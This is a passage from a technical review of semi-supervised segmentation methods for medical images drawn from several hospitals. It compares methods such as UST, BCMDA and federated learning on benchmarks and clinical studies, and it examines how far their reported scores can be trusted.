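where $T$ is the teacher's outline. The result is a second pseudo-label for the whole unlabeled scan, which the teacher produced with labeled tissue in view. The student trains on it only where it agrees with the teacher's direct outline of the scan and both are at least 95% confident. This check has a limit. The same teacher makes both outlines, so an error that a scanner causes in either setting will pass.

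Both kinds of guidance start weak. At step $t$ of $T_{\max}$, the loss on the composites has the weight

$$\lambda(t)=e^{-5(1-t/T_{\max})}$$

and the loss for guidance back to the unlabeled scan has the weight $\lambda^2$. Halfway through training, these are 0.08 and 0.007, and at the end both are 1. The model thus learns mostly from expert labels until its pseudo-labels have had time to improve.

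Pasting leaves a visible seam, because each side of the rectangle keeps its own scanner's look. The last step narrows that difference with a Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes of the broadest waves hold overall brightness and contrast, which vary with the scanner. Edges depend mostly on the phases and the finer waves. Ma and colleagues blend the unlabeled scan's broad amplitudes into the labeled one and keep its phases:

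$$x^{u}=\mathcal F^{-1}\Big[M_\beta\odot\mathcal F^{A}(u)+(1-M_\beta)\odot\mathcal F^{A}(x),\ \mathcal F^{P}(x)\Big]$$

$\mathcal F^A$ gives the amplitudes, $\mathcal F^P$ gives the phases, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns them back into an image. The mask $M_\beta$ is zero except in a block of roughly 5×5 of the lowest frequencies, out of 65,536 in a 256×256 retinal image. In that block it equals a mixing weight between 0 and $t/T_{\max}$, so the restyling can get stronger as training proceeds. If the average brightness is 100 in the labeled image and 140 in the unlabeled one, a mixing weight of 0.5 gives a restyled image with an average of 120.

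The restyled image keeps its own anatomy and its expert outline, so this step adds variety without relying on any pseudo-label.

### Which part does the work

Ma and colleagues switched parts of the method on and off, using only the retinal photographs.

| Parts in use | Average Dice |
|---|---|
| FixMatch, for comparison | 83.39% |
| Pasting | 85.78% |
| Pasting and guidance back to the unlabeled scans | 86.89% |
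| Pasting and gradual Fourier mixing | 86.95% |
| Pasting, guidance, and Fourier mixing at random strength from the start | 86.82% |
| Pasting, guidance and gradual Fourier mixing | 87.66% |

Pasting alone accounts for more than half of the gain over FixMatch. The evidence for the rest of the gain is weaker. When the team repeated the full method in 2025, the results averaged 87.20% with a standard deviation of 0.66, so the 0.84-point gap between gradual and random Fourier mixing could be partly due to chance.

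In a second set of experiments, Ma and colleagues added individual techniques from other papers to FixMatch. These experiments are more informative because they cover all three collections.

| Added to FixMatch | Retinal photographs | Prostate MRI | Heart MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.4 | 74.4 | 83.0 |
| CutMix (pastes rectangles) | 85.6 | 85.7 | 83.3 |
| CowMix (pastes irregular shapes) | 86.0 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
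| ClassMix (pastes predicted objects) | 84.4 | 71.3 | 79.5 |
| Fourier style transfer | 84.7 | 68.9 | 81.3 |
| Full UST, for comparison | 87.7 | 88.0 | 84.3 |

On the prostate, CutMix, a pasting technique that predates the benchmark, accounts for 11.3 of the 13.6 points by which UST beats FixMatch. On the heart, FixMatch was already strong, and no addition made much difference. A team could therefore get much of the benefit by adding a few lines of pasting code to FixMatch.

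ClassMix, which pastes whole predicted objects, worked worse than pasting shapes that ignore the anatomy. Where the predicted outline of an organ is wrong, ClassMix cuts in the wrong place. In a related test with 20 prostate labels, the 2025 paper reports 81.5% for rectangles placed to contain the whole prostate, as outlined by an expert, and 84.8% for random rectangles. Ma and colleagues suggest that random cuts produce more varied images, and that this matters more than keeping the organ in one piece.

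Fourier style transfer is the same kind of operation as the last step of UST, but it lowered FixMatch's score on the prostate by 5.5 points. This version restyles the unlabeled scans to look like the labeled ones, without a gradual build-up. Its effect depended on which hospital the labels came from. With labels from BIDMC, it cut FixMatch's score from 56.1% to 33.3%, but with labels from BMC, another of the six hospitals, it raised the score from 69.2% to 80.9%. Style mixing is at best a useful addition to pasting, and using it instead of pasting is risky.

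### Later methods and fewer labels

The three collections have become the standard test for this problem, and methods now differ most with very few labels. The table combines the 2025 reruns with the results in BCMDA. Each column gives the number of labeled images.

| Method | Retina, 20 | Prostate, 40 | Prostate, 20 | Heart, 20 | Heart, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled-only baseline | 60.8 | 29.6 | 20.1 | 48.4 | 30.6 |
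| FixMatch | 83.4 | 74.6 | 60.9 | 83.0 | 76.6 |
| UST | 87.2 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 84.7 | 77.8 |
| UST-RUN | 88.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 81.4 |
| BCMDA | 89.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 82.3 |
| One source fully labeled | 88.5 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

UST loses 11 points on the prostate when the number of labels falls from 40 to 20. Ma and colleagues designed UST-RUN to fix this. UST pastes only between labeled and unlabeled images, and 20 labeled slices from one hospital offer little variety. UST-RUN also pastes from unlabeled scans whose pseudo-labels look trustworthy. It scores each scan by how much the teacher and student disagree,

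$$h=1-\text{Dice}(\text{teacher's outline},\ \text{student's outline})$$

and keeps a running list of 20 scans with low $h$ as extra sources of patches. For the scan with the highest $h$ in each batch, it pastes in a labeled region large enough to cover both the expert's outline and the predicted organ, so that the student gets correct labels where the pseudo-label is worst.

Agreement between the student and its averaged teacher was informative here, even though such a teacher tends to share its student's mistakes. In a run with BIDMC labels, the trusted scans had more accurate pseudo-labels than the pool as a whole in every pass through the data. With 20 labels, picking both kinds of scan at random lowered the segmentation score from 84.8% to 77.1%.

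Of the 1,470 unlabeled scans, however, about 500 were never on the trusted list, and about 200 were on it more than ten times. Ma and colleagues counted by scan rather than by hospital. If the scans that were never selected come mostly from one or two hospitals, the method takes few of its extra patches from the scanners whose images it most needs to learn.

BCMDA replaces the Fourier step. Song and colleagues argue that swapping low frequencies can add noise, and that restyling only the labeled images still leaves them different from the unlabeled ones. BCMDA uses the network's internal features to compare every pixel of a shrunken labeled image with every pixel of an unlabeled one, then repaints each labeled pixel as a weighted average of the unlabeled pixels that resemble it. It also repaints the unlabeled image from the labeled one in the same way, and blends each repainted image with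 its original.

Suppose a labeled pixel has a brightness of 60, and its closest matches in the unlabeled scan have brightnesses of 100, 120 and 90, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The repainted value is their weighted average, 104. Song and colleagues give the repainted value a weight of 0.65 for MRI, so blending it with the original gives a final brightness of about 89. Both images move toward each other in brightness, so pasting between them leaves a fainter seam.

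In the tests on retinal photographs, pasting alone scored 85.98%. Adding the repainted images raised this to 88.37%, while adding Fourier style transfer instead gave 87.48%. Further additions to the version with repainted images, mainly a second classifier that corrects doubtful pseudo-labels, raised the score to 88.95%. The method depends on the network interpreting both images correctly. Song and colleagues show cases in which it misinterpreted the pixels and the repainted scan had blurred textures and a misshapen organ.

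BCMDA's headline gain is 11 points over UST with 20 prostate labels. But its tables leave out UST-RUN, which had already achieved most of that gain. BCMDA consistently beats UST-RUN's published figures, but only by 1.8 points in that test and about 1 point or less in the others.

Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Invariant Mixed-Domain Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation*, tried to remove the hospital's signature from the network's features. They found that UST's features still fall into separate clusters by source. Because a pooled archive may lack a record of where each scan came from, their method finds the clusters itself. It then pulls each cluster toward the labeled images by shrinking the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two groups of features:

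$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(u,u')]+\mathbb E[k(l,l')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(u,l)]$$

Here $u$ and $l$ are features of unlabeled and labeled images, and $k$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for distant ones. If the average similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.6 between the groups, the result is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.6. The result is zero when the groups have the same distribution.

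The alignment mixed the clusters as intended but hardly changed the outlines. On the retinal photographs, pasting raised Lam and colleagues' score from 83.06% to 86.89%, and adding alignment raised it to 86.99%. Their full method beat their rerun of UST by 0.08 points on the retina and 0.10 on the heart, far less than UST varies from run to run. A network can outline well even if its features still reveal the source of the scan, just as the pathology foundation models could still diagnose well. Making features independent of the hospital seems to add little once pasting is in place.

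### Choosing which scans to label

All these methods start from a fixed set of labeled images. With so few, which images are labeled could matter a great deal. In the 2025 reruns, the left-ventricle baseline trained only on labeled images from one scanner manufacturer averaged 41.7%, with a standard deviation of 22.1.

Yan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, pick the images to label before training begins. DINOv2, a general image model, turns each scan into a list of numbers, and scans with similar lists count as close together. The program starts with the scan farthest from the average. It then adds scans one at a time, each time choosing

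$$s^*=\arg\max_{i}\ \Big(w_i\cdot\min_{s\in\text{chosen}}\text{dist}(e_i,e_s)\Big)$$

where $e_i$ is the list of numbers for scan $i$, and $w_i$ is between 0.3 and 1 and is higher for scans with close neighbors. The distance favors scans unlike those already chosen, and the weight holds back oddities. A scan at distance 0.8 with a weight of 0.4 scores 0.32 and loses to a more typical one at distance 0.5 with a weight of 1.

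On prostate MRI with two labeled patients, Yan and colleagues reached a Dice score of 87.3%, 5.3 points above UniV2, a recent semi-supervised method. Their choice of patients explains only part of this result, because they also used a new form of pasting that draws on a memory of earlier patches.

Their data are not divided by hospital, so the results don't show how well the selection would work on a pool like the one in Ma and colleagues' benchmark. It should suit such a pool, because scans from an unfamiliar scanner lie far from those already chosen. But the weight depends on each scan's 20 nearest neighbors, so if a hospital contributes fewer than 20 scans, they could look like outliers and the program might not select them. The method also requires experts who can label scans from any hospital in the pool, while the benchmark assumes only one hospital has them.

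### How far to trust the scores

Ma and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and later papers reused many of the results. The UA-MT and FixMatch results in BCMDA match those in Ma and colleagues' 2025 paper to the second decimal, and most of the results in Lam and colleagues match those in the 2024 paper. Several papers therefore report the same failure of UA-MT from one team's runs. That team tuned its own method for this benchmark, and UA-MT might do better with equal tuning.

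The leading results have some independent support. Lam and colleagues reran UST and got 86.91% on the retina and 84.25% on the heart, close to the 87.66% and 84.31% in the original paper. Their baseline, which closely resembles FixMatch, scored 83.06%, compared with the 83.39% Ma and colleagues reported for FixMatch. None of these teams independently reran the prostate experiments, where the methods differ most.

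The published scores may also be somewhat too high. Each of the three collections is split into training and test images, with no separate set for tuning. Song and colleagues use a different blending weight for retinal photographs than for MRI, and the papers compare such settings by their Dice scores. If those scores come from the test images, the published results are inflated. Papers in this line of work have also ranked every method on the same 357 prostate slices, which favors methods that happen to suit those slices.

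Most of these experiments also score single slices, although neighboring slices of one patient are nearly identical and a surgeon or radiotherapist needs the outline of the whole organ. Song and colleagues tested BCMDA on 3D abdominal CT scans, where it scored 71.2% and the next best method 68.4%, but that test had no deliberate difference between hospitals.

### A hospital outside the pool

Ma and colleagues' benchmark tests on new patients, but every test image comes from a source that also supplied unlabeled training images. For most test images, the benchmark therefore measures how well a method adapts to a hospital whose unlabeled images it trained on. It gives no evidence about performance at hospitals that contributed no images.

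Song and colleagues, who are not the BCMDA team, tested that case in 2025 with a method called dual-supervised asymmetric co-training (DAC). They removed one source from the training data, took labels from one of the others, and pooled the unlabeled images from all that remained.

DAC starts from the two networks of cross pseudo supervision and adds a comparison of their internal features. One network processes the original image and the other a restyled copy, and the loss penalizes any difference between their features. This gives some training signal even where the pseudo-label is wrong. To keep the networks different, DAC also trains one to locate a pasted patch and the other to predict how far a patch has been rotated.

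The table gives average Dice scores at sources not used in training. EPL is the earlier method whose optic cup score fell to 20.7% when the labels came from one particular center. SOFR is designed for a fully labeled source.

| Task and share of one source labeled | Bidirectional copy-paste | SOFR | EPL | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic cup, 10% | 66.0 | 63.8 | 63.4 | 76.4 |
| Optic disc, 10% | 82.3 | 82.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
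| Gray matter of the spinal cord, 20% | 72.8 | 62.0 | 74.6 | 82.5 |
| Bowel polyps, 25% | 54.3 | 61.7 | 72.2 | 75.4 |

In the polyp row, the labels come from the Oslo collection, and the average covers only the three collections that contributed no training images. The published average also includes test images from the two collections that contributed training images.

DAC's advantage is largest on the small optic cup and the spinal cord, and slight on the easier optic disc. It also prevents the worst failures, scoring 67.2% in the case where EPL scored 20.7%. In a test with one retinal center held out, the average score for cup and disc was 77.7% for the two networks alone, 80.7% with the feature comparison, 81.5% with the side tasks and 83.4% with both. When both networks had the same side task, the average was at most 82.0%, which supports the idea that differences between the networks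 help.

Bidirectional copy-paste was tested in both benchmarks, so its results give a rough check on how much the source of the unlabeled images matters. It averaged 83.1% for cup and disc when the test centers had contributed unlabeled photographs and 74.2% when the test center had contributed none. The gap is consistent with the expectation that unlabeled images help most at the hospitals they come from, but the two experiments also used different networks and different numbers of labels, which may explain some of it.

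Song and colleagues' results tables have no labeled-only baseline, so they compare ways of using outside unlabeled images without showing whether those images helped. Training on the labeled images alone for each held-out source would provide that baseline. A second run for each source, adding its unlabeled scans to the pool and leaving everything else unchanged, would show whether scans from the held-out source help.

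## Retrospective clinical studies tested at outside hospitals

Clinical research teams usually train one model with unlabeled scans and one without, then test both on patients from hospitals that contributed no training data, a step called external validation. Song and colleagues' tables don't include this comparison. Nearly all the clinical studies are retrospective, meaning they reuse scans and slides that hospitals already had on file.

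### Brain metastases: unlabeled scans from Stanford, tests in Oslo, San Francisco and Yale

Ottesen, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Semi‐Supervised Learning Allows for Improved Segmentation With Reduced Annotations of Brain Metastases*, trained networks to outline tumors that had spread to the brain. Both the 105 labeled and 519 unlabeled training scans came from Stanford. The team ran each method with all 105 labeled scans and again with a random 52. They used a fifth of the labeled scans only to pick the best version of each model, which left 84 or 41 for training.

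Testing used 51 scans from Stanford, 65 from Oslo University Hospital, 324 from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and 200 from Yale. The table gives average Dice scores for the labeled-only baseline, mean teacher, and cross pseudo supervision, in which two networks generate labels for each other.

| Test hospital | Baseline, 52 labels | Mean teacher, 52 | Cross pseudo, 52 | Baseline, 105 labels | Mean teacher, 105 | Cross pseudo, 105 |
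|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Oslo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| UCSF | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Yale | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With 52 labeled scans, cross pseudo supervision raised the score over the baseline by 6.3% at Stanford, 8.2% in Oslo, 8.6% at UCSF and 15.4% at Yale. With 105 labeled scans, the gains shrank to 3.6%, 2.0%, 1.8% and 4.7%, respectively. At every hospital, training on 52 labeled scans plus the 519 unlabeled ones worked about as well as training on 105 labeled scans alone.

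Scans from Stanford helped most at Yale, even though none of them came from a Yale scanner. Doubling the number of labels also improved the baseline most at Yale, from 0.60 to 0.70. A network trained on 41 scans seems to have learned the task too poorly to handle unfamiliar images reliably, and more scans of any kind seem to have helped. This fits Castro and colleagues' explanation for gains in outlining. The unlabeled set was also more varied than the labeled one, because it included follow-up scans taken after treatment.

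The mean teacher did less well. With 105 labels, it beat the baseline by 1.4% at Stanford but fell short of it by 1.0% in Oslo, 2.3% at UCSF and 0.2% at Yale. The paper's conclusion that all the tested methods improved on the baseline is therefore wrong for the mean teacher. However, these losses are smaller than the spread between runs, so they are better described as no effect than as harm. A third method trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of two scans matches the same blend of its predictions for each scan. This method scored between the other two with 52 labels and never scored below the baseline.

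Dice scores also don't show whether the model finds each tumor, which matters most for treatment. With 52 labels, cross pseudo supervision found 2,116 of the 3,341 metastases at UCSF, 90 fewer than the baseline, while false alarms dropped from 2.5 to 1.2 per scan. Much of the gain in Dice probably came from fewer false alarms. With 105 labels, the model found 155 more metastases than the baseline but raised 2.3 false alarms per scan instead of 1.8. A radiologist can dismiss a false alarm, but a missed tumor may go untreated, so the version with the larger Dice gain is not clearly more useful.

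Every model scored far higher in Oslo than at Stanford, where it was trained. The Oslo patients had about 2.4 metastases per scan, compared with 17 in the Stanford test set, and all the models did poorly on small ones. Scans from an outside hospital can be easier than those from the original one, so training methods can only be compared within the same hospital.

Ottesen and colleagues also swapped the hospitals, training on 50 labeled and 199 unlabeled scans from UCSF. Cross pseudo supervision beat the baseline by 3.3% at Stanford, 11.1% in Oslo, 3.0% at UCSF and 14.9% at Yale. Only the Yale gain was statistically significant, but the pattern matches the original experiment, so the original result is unlikely to be a fluke of the Stanford data. However, each figure is an average over five models, any two of which share three quarters of their training scans, so the spread between the models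 understates how much a new set of labeled scans could change the result.

### Colorectal cancer: 13 centers, but one source of training images

*Accurate recognition of colorectal cancer with semi-supervised deep learning on pathological images* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers 13,111 tissue slides from 8,803 people at 13 centers. Nearly all of the slides were used for testing. For training, pathologists cut 842 slides from Xiangya Hospital in Changsha, China, into 62,919 labeled patches.

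The team trained on the patches from 70% of these slides, about 44,100 in total. For the main comparison they kept the labels of 6,300 patches and hid the other 37,800. In a harder version they kept only 3,150 labels. No other center supplied unlabeled images, so this is again the same-hospital arrangement, and a very strict form of it because every training slide contributed both labeled and unlabeled patches. Yu and colleagues chose this design because slides differ in staining and cancer subtype, and they wanted the unlabeled patches to resemble the labeled ones.

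Labeling a few patches on every slide makes the labeling savings look better than they would be in a hospital. To copy the experiment, a pathologist would have to open about 590 slides and label 11 patches on each. Labeling 84 slides completely and leaving the other 505 unlabeled would take the same number of labels and is a more natural way to save effort. But then the labeled and unlabeled patches would come from different patients and staining runs, which the study did not test.

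The team used a mean teacher, with both networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The model classifies patches, but the team needed a diagnosis for each patient. If a model wrongly flags 1% of normal patches, a healthy slide with 1,000 patches will have about ten false positives, so nearly every patient would be diagnosed with cancer if one flagged patch were enough. They therefore counted a slide as cancerous only if four adjoining patches were flagged, and a patient as having cancer if any of their slides was cancerous. The table gives AUC.

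| Training patches | Patches, Xiangya | Patches, German collection | Patients, Xiangya | Patients, average of 12 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,300 labeled | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.964 | 0.819 |
| 6,300 labeled, 37,800 unlabeled | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| 44,100 labeled | 0.994 | 0.979 | 0.992 | 0.980 |

As with the brain scans, the unlabeled images helped most on data from outside the hospital that supplied them. The baseline dropped from 0.964 on Xiangya's patients to an average of 0.819, while the semi-supervised model barely dropped. The semi-supervised model came close to the fully labeled model, though it trailed by up to 0.04 at a Guangzhou hospital and a clinical laboratory. The difference between these two models' averages was not significant (p = 0.117), but with only 12 test sets this is weak evidence that they are equal.

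Six pathologists with 1 to 18 years of experience then read slides from 1,576 patients at ten centers. Their average AUC was 0.969, compared with 0.972 for the semi-supervised model, which ranked fifth among the six pathologists and two models. The pathologists saw only the slides, without the clinical information they would normally have.

Testing on 13 centers was easier than it sounds. The ten hospitals and the laboratory, all in China, had their slides digitized on the same model of scanner, so the differences among them came from staining and patients. The Cancer Genome Atlas, the American archive, added slides from elsewhere, but only five of its 446 patients were free of cancer. The paper also reports an AUC for a Beijing hospital whose 100 patients were all cancer-free, even though an AUC can't be calculated without patients who have cancer. Neither problem is enough to explain the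 gap between 0.819 and 0.974, but the average is not very precise.

### COVID-19 scans from three countries, without sharing images

Both of those studies kept the unlabeled images at one hospital. Hospitals rarely combine their archives, partly because of privacy rules. Federated learning avoids the need to combine them by sending the model to each hospital and leaving the scans where they are. *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning for COVID Region Segmentation in Chest CT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used this method to outline infected lung tissue on scans from hospitals in Hubei, Tokyo and Milan. In each experiment, the model trained on labeled scans at one hospital and unlabeled scans at another, and was tested on scans from the third.

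A central server sends the current model to every participating hospital. Each hospital trains it for 400 steps on its own scans and sends back only the change in the weights, $\Delta_i$. The server averages the changes, updates the model and sends it out again:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\sum_i \hat w_i\,\Delta_i,\qquad \hat w_i=\frac{n_i}{\sum_k n_k}\,w_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of steps hospital $i$ trained for, and $w_i$ is the importance the researchers assign to it. Suppose one weight in the network starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.60 at the labeled hospital and 0.52 at the unlabeled one. If both hospitals count equally, the new value is 0.56.

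The hospital with labels trains in the normal way, while the hospital without them uses a method similar to FixMatch. It outlines each scan with the model it has received, keeps the regions where the model is at least 90% confident, and trains the model to produce the same outline on a copy with altered brightness. Its learning rate is a twentieth of the labeled hospital's. It joins only after the labeled hospital has trained alone for 500 passes through its data, because the outlines from a half-trained model would not be useful for training.

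Training at the two hospitals is less closely linked than training on labeled and unlabeled images in ordinary semi-supervised learning. The model at the unlabeled hospital trains on its own pseudo-labels for 400 steps at a time, with no expert labels to correct it. When Yang and colleagues synchronized the hospitals' models more often, results improved at the unlabeled hospital and worsened slightly at the labeled one.

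The next table shows the change in Dice score compared with a baseline model trained only on data from the labeled hospital. The baseline scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.63. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Labels from | Unlabeled scans from | Change at the labeled hospital | Change at the unlabeled hospital | Change at the remaining hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Japan | −0.006 | +0.012 | −0.009 |
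| China | Italy | −0.011 | −0.026 | −0.009 |
| Japan | China | −0.003 | −0.001 | +0.017 |
| Japan | Italy | 0.000 | +0.005 | −0.008 |
| Italy | China | −0.028 | −0.022 | −0.043 |
| Italy | Japan | −0.021 | −0.019 | −0.019 |

Performance improved at the unlabeled hospital in two of the six arrangements, by no more than the variation between runs, and at the remaining hospital in one. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that unlabeled data from other hospitals are valuable for training a model that generalizes.

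The losses were largest when Italy supplied the labels. The same radiologists had outlined the Chinese and Japanese scans, while radiologists from two countries outlined the Italian ones, and many Italian patients were scanned later in the illness. Bad pseudo-labels can't fully explain the losses, however. When China and Italy both supplied expert labels, the federated model scored 0.560 on Italian scans, well below the 0.607 that Italy reached alone. Averaging models from hospitals that differ this much seems to lower performance even without unlabeled scans.

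Labeling a small number of Japanese scans worked better. Training on 447 labeled scans from China together with unlabeled Japanese scans gave an average score of 0.590 in Japan, and the best single run with other settings reached 0.598. Training on just 30 labeled Japanese scans gave an average of 0.625. A hospital in Tokyo's position would have done better to spend a few days outlining its own scans, plus about as many again to check the model.

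Yang and colleagues also replaced the unlabeled hospital's scans with three outside collections that contained no COVID-19: 101 men with normal lungs, 474 scans from a public lung-nodule dataset, and 38 patients with other kinds of pneumonia. With labels from China, the models scored between 0.588 and 0.593 in Japan, as well as with Japan's own scans, so the small gain there probably did not come from adapting to Japanese scanners. The team suggests that models learn from healthy lungs to avoid false alarms. But the same models did worse than the baseline in both China and Italy, and each result comes from a single run.

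Changing the settings affected the scores more than the method improved them. In another set of single runs, giving the unlabeled hospital the same weight as the labeled one produced a score of 0.546 in Japan, below the baseline of 0.578, while giving it a quarter of that weight produced 0.592. The team tried combinations of settings and kept the best performers. If scores at the unlabeled hospital guided that choice, the results are optimistic, because a hospital without labels can't compute those scores. The federation was also simulated. The team compared it with ordinary training on the pooled scans, so it evidently had all of them in one place.

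### A working federation of eight hospitals

In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) connected eight German university hospitals that together held 8,104 heart CT scans. The patients had a narrowed aortic valve, and doctors need measurements from the scan to plan its replacement. Every hospital had marked some landmarks around the valve, but only a few had marked the membranous septum (a thin wall near the heart's electrical pathways) or outlined calcium deposits. A large share of the scans had no labels.

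Training had two stages. In the first, the hospitals with each kind of label jointly trained a U-Net for it. In the second, those U-Nets produced pseudo-labels for the unlabeled scans at every hospital, and a transformer called SWIN-UNETR was trained on all three tasks from these pseudo-labels. Its last layers were then trained on the expert labels. At least one hospital was always held out of training. This is the pooled arrangement, and the table gives results for the transformer and its U-Net teacher at the held-out hospitals.

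| Task | Teacher | Transformer, expert labels only | Transformer, pseudo-labels then expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve and coronary landmarks, error in mm | 3.75 | 3.98 | 3.54 |
| Membranous septum, error in mm | 3.75 | 3.30 | 3.29 |
| Calcium, Dice score | 0.391 | 0.692 | 0.670 |

The outcome depended on how good the teacher was. The teacher was better than the transformer on the landmarks, and its pseudo-labels lowered the transformer's error. It was a little worse on the septum, where the transformer's performance didn't change, and much worse on calcium, where the transformer got slightly worse. Three tasks are too few to prove a rule, and errors varied by 1.5 to 3 millimeters between patients, so even the landmark gain could be noise. But it would have been easy to compare the two networks at a hospital outside the training group before using either one as a teacher.

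Later federated methods mostly try to improve the pseudo-labels or the averaging. The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* describes FedMix, by Wicaksana and colleagues, which lets hospitals without outlines make pseudo-labels by cross pseudo supervision and sets each hospital's influence based on its training loss. FedMix outlined breast tumors on ultrasound better than two earlier federated methods. *Federated learning framework for medical image analysis* describes other methods that remove suspect pseudo-labels or keep part of the model specific to each hospital. Training loss is an imperfect basis for setting a hospital's influence, though, because a hospital whose model fits its own wrong pseudo-labels also has a low loss.

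### Scans that hospitals know something about

Hospitals usually have a report or biopsy result for a scan, and that information can rule out many wrong pseudo-labels without anyone drawing an outline.

Pooch, Agrotis and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-supervised learning in prostate MRI tumor detection approaches fully supervised performance*, tested semi-supervised learning on 1,500 prostate scans. Tissue tests had shown aggressive cancer in 425 of them, and experts had outlined it in 220. A model trained on those 220 scans outlined the cancer in the other 205, and a radiologist then outlined it in the same 205. This allows an unusually direct comparison because only the source of the outlines differs.

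The external tests used 574 men from PROMIS, a British trial, and 158 men from a German hospital. The unlabeled, machine-outlined scans again came from the same source as the training scans, this time a group of hospitals. The last column counts patients at both test sites whose cancer the model would miss if it were set to give false alarms for half of the men without cancer.

| Outlines used in training | AUC, PROMIS | AUC, German hospital | Patients with missed cancer |
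|---|---|---|---|
| 220 by experts | 0.61 | 0.78 | 145 |
| 220 by experts, 205 by the model | 0.65 | 0.81 | 119 |
| The same, with a mean-teacher network | 0.66 | 0.86 | 102 |
| 425 by experts | 0.68 | 0.87 | 95 |

With the same network, training with the machine's outlines closed about half of the gap in missed cancers (26 of 50 patients). The mean-teacher version closed most of it, but it also used a different network and loss, and Pooch and colleagues did not train it on the 220 expert outlines alone. It is therefore unclear how much of its advantage comes from the extra scans. On PROMIS, neither semi-supervised model was significantly better than the baseline at locating individual tumors, possibly because machine-drawn outlines are often slightly misplaced.

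In an earlier prostate study, the benefit shrank as the number of expert labels grew. Bosma and colleagues (2023) had 7,756 scans and used radiology reports to guide the pseudo-labels, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Optimizing Diagnosis in Prostate Cancer*. With 100 expert-labeled scans, AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the baseline. The advantage was 0.09 with 300 labels, 0.05 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 3,050. We would expect this decline if the unlabeled scans mainly stabilize a model trained on too few labels.

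Semi-supervised learning can also fail when there are too few labeled images. *Similarity-guided swarm of models* (2025) reports a test of tumor outlining on tissue slides, with 5 labeled and 200 unlabeled. Both ordinary pseudo-labeling and the paper's own method did worse than training on the 5 labeled slides alone. Most of the unlabeled slides did not resemble any of the labeled ones, and five slides were apparently too few to produce a usable teacher model.

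Intracranial hemorrhage is the clearest case in which outside unlabeled images helped. In *Semi-supervised Learning for Generalizable Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Segmentation*, Lin and Yuh (2024) trained on labeled head CT scans from one collection and unlabeled scans from a second, then tested on a third. They followed the Noisy Student method, in which a model is trained to completion and then serves as the teacher for a new round of training. AUC rose from 0.907 to 0.939 and the Dice score from 0.809 to 0.829, according to the review *AI-Based Approaches for the Identification and Quantification of Traumatic Brain Injury*.

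The way Lin and Yuh chose positive scans may explain why this worked when outside X-rays had ruined the COVID-19 classifiers. They ranked the unlabeled scans by the teacher's predicted probability of bleeding and treated only the top 10% as positive, instead of using a fixed confidence threshold. A scanner that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. In the worked example with 10% of hospital B's patients diseased, hospital A's cut-off mislabels 27.8% of the patients. Calling the top 10% diseased puts the cut-off at about 3.07 and mislabels 3.5%, almost as few as the best possible rule. This method requires knowing roughly how common the disease is. If the true rate were 2%, at least four fifths of the scans labeled positive would be healthy.

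### What scans already on file cannot show

All of these teams chose which patients to include after the patients' hospital care had ended. Yu and colleagues kept a slide for their patient-level tests only if senior pathologists agreed on the diagnosis, which excluded the doubtful cases where help would be most useful. Every patient in the study by Ottesen and colleagues had metastases, so the study did not measure how often the model would mark a tumor in a healthy brain.

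Selection also affects how often a model's alarms are right. About two thirds of the people in the colorectal collection had cancer. In that collection, a model that catches 95% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of people without cancer would be right in 97% of its alarms. In a clinic where 5% of patients have cancer, half of its alarms would be wrong, although its AUC would be the same.

The labels can be unreliable too. Doctors normally take a biopsy only where they suspect something, so a patient whose cancer doesn't show on the scan is recorded as healthy, and a model that misses the cancer is scored as correct. PROMIS avoided this by taking samples every 5 millimeters from all of its patients. The best model of Pooch and colleagues had an AUC of 0.89 on patients mostly from its own hospitals and 0.68 on PROMIS. They attribute the drop partly to the more thorough biopsies and partly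 to the age of the scans, which hospitals took in 2012 on weaker magnets, but the two effects can't be separated with these data.

None of these studies measured what changes when doctors use a model. *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification* (2026) does not claim that its models are ready for clinical use, and it names two problems to solve before a trial: the models are systematically overconfident, and it tested them on patches instead of whole slides. A prospective study would finalize the model in advance and run it on every patient who arrives afterward, including those with blurred scans or no clear diagnosis. It would also prevent researchers from seeing the outside hospital's scores while they were still choosing settings.

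## International competitions with hidden test hospitals

In a competition, the organizers withhold the expert outlines on the test patients' scans and run every team's finished program on those scans. No team sees the test scores while choosing its settings. Each team also tunes its own method, so the comparison doesn't depend on one laboratory's reruns of its rivals' methods. But entries differ in many ways, and a ranking can't show which difference mattered. Measuring the effect of unlabeled scans still requires training the same program with and without them.

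### FLARE22: 50 labeled scans and 2,000 unlabeled ones

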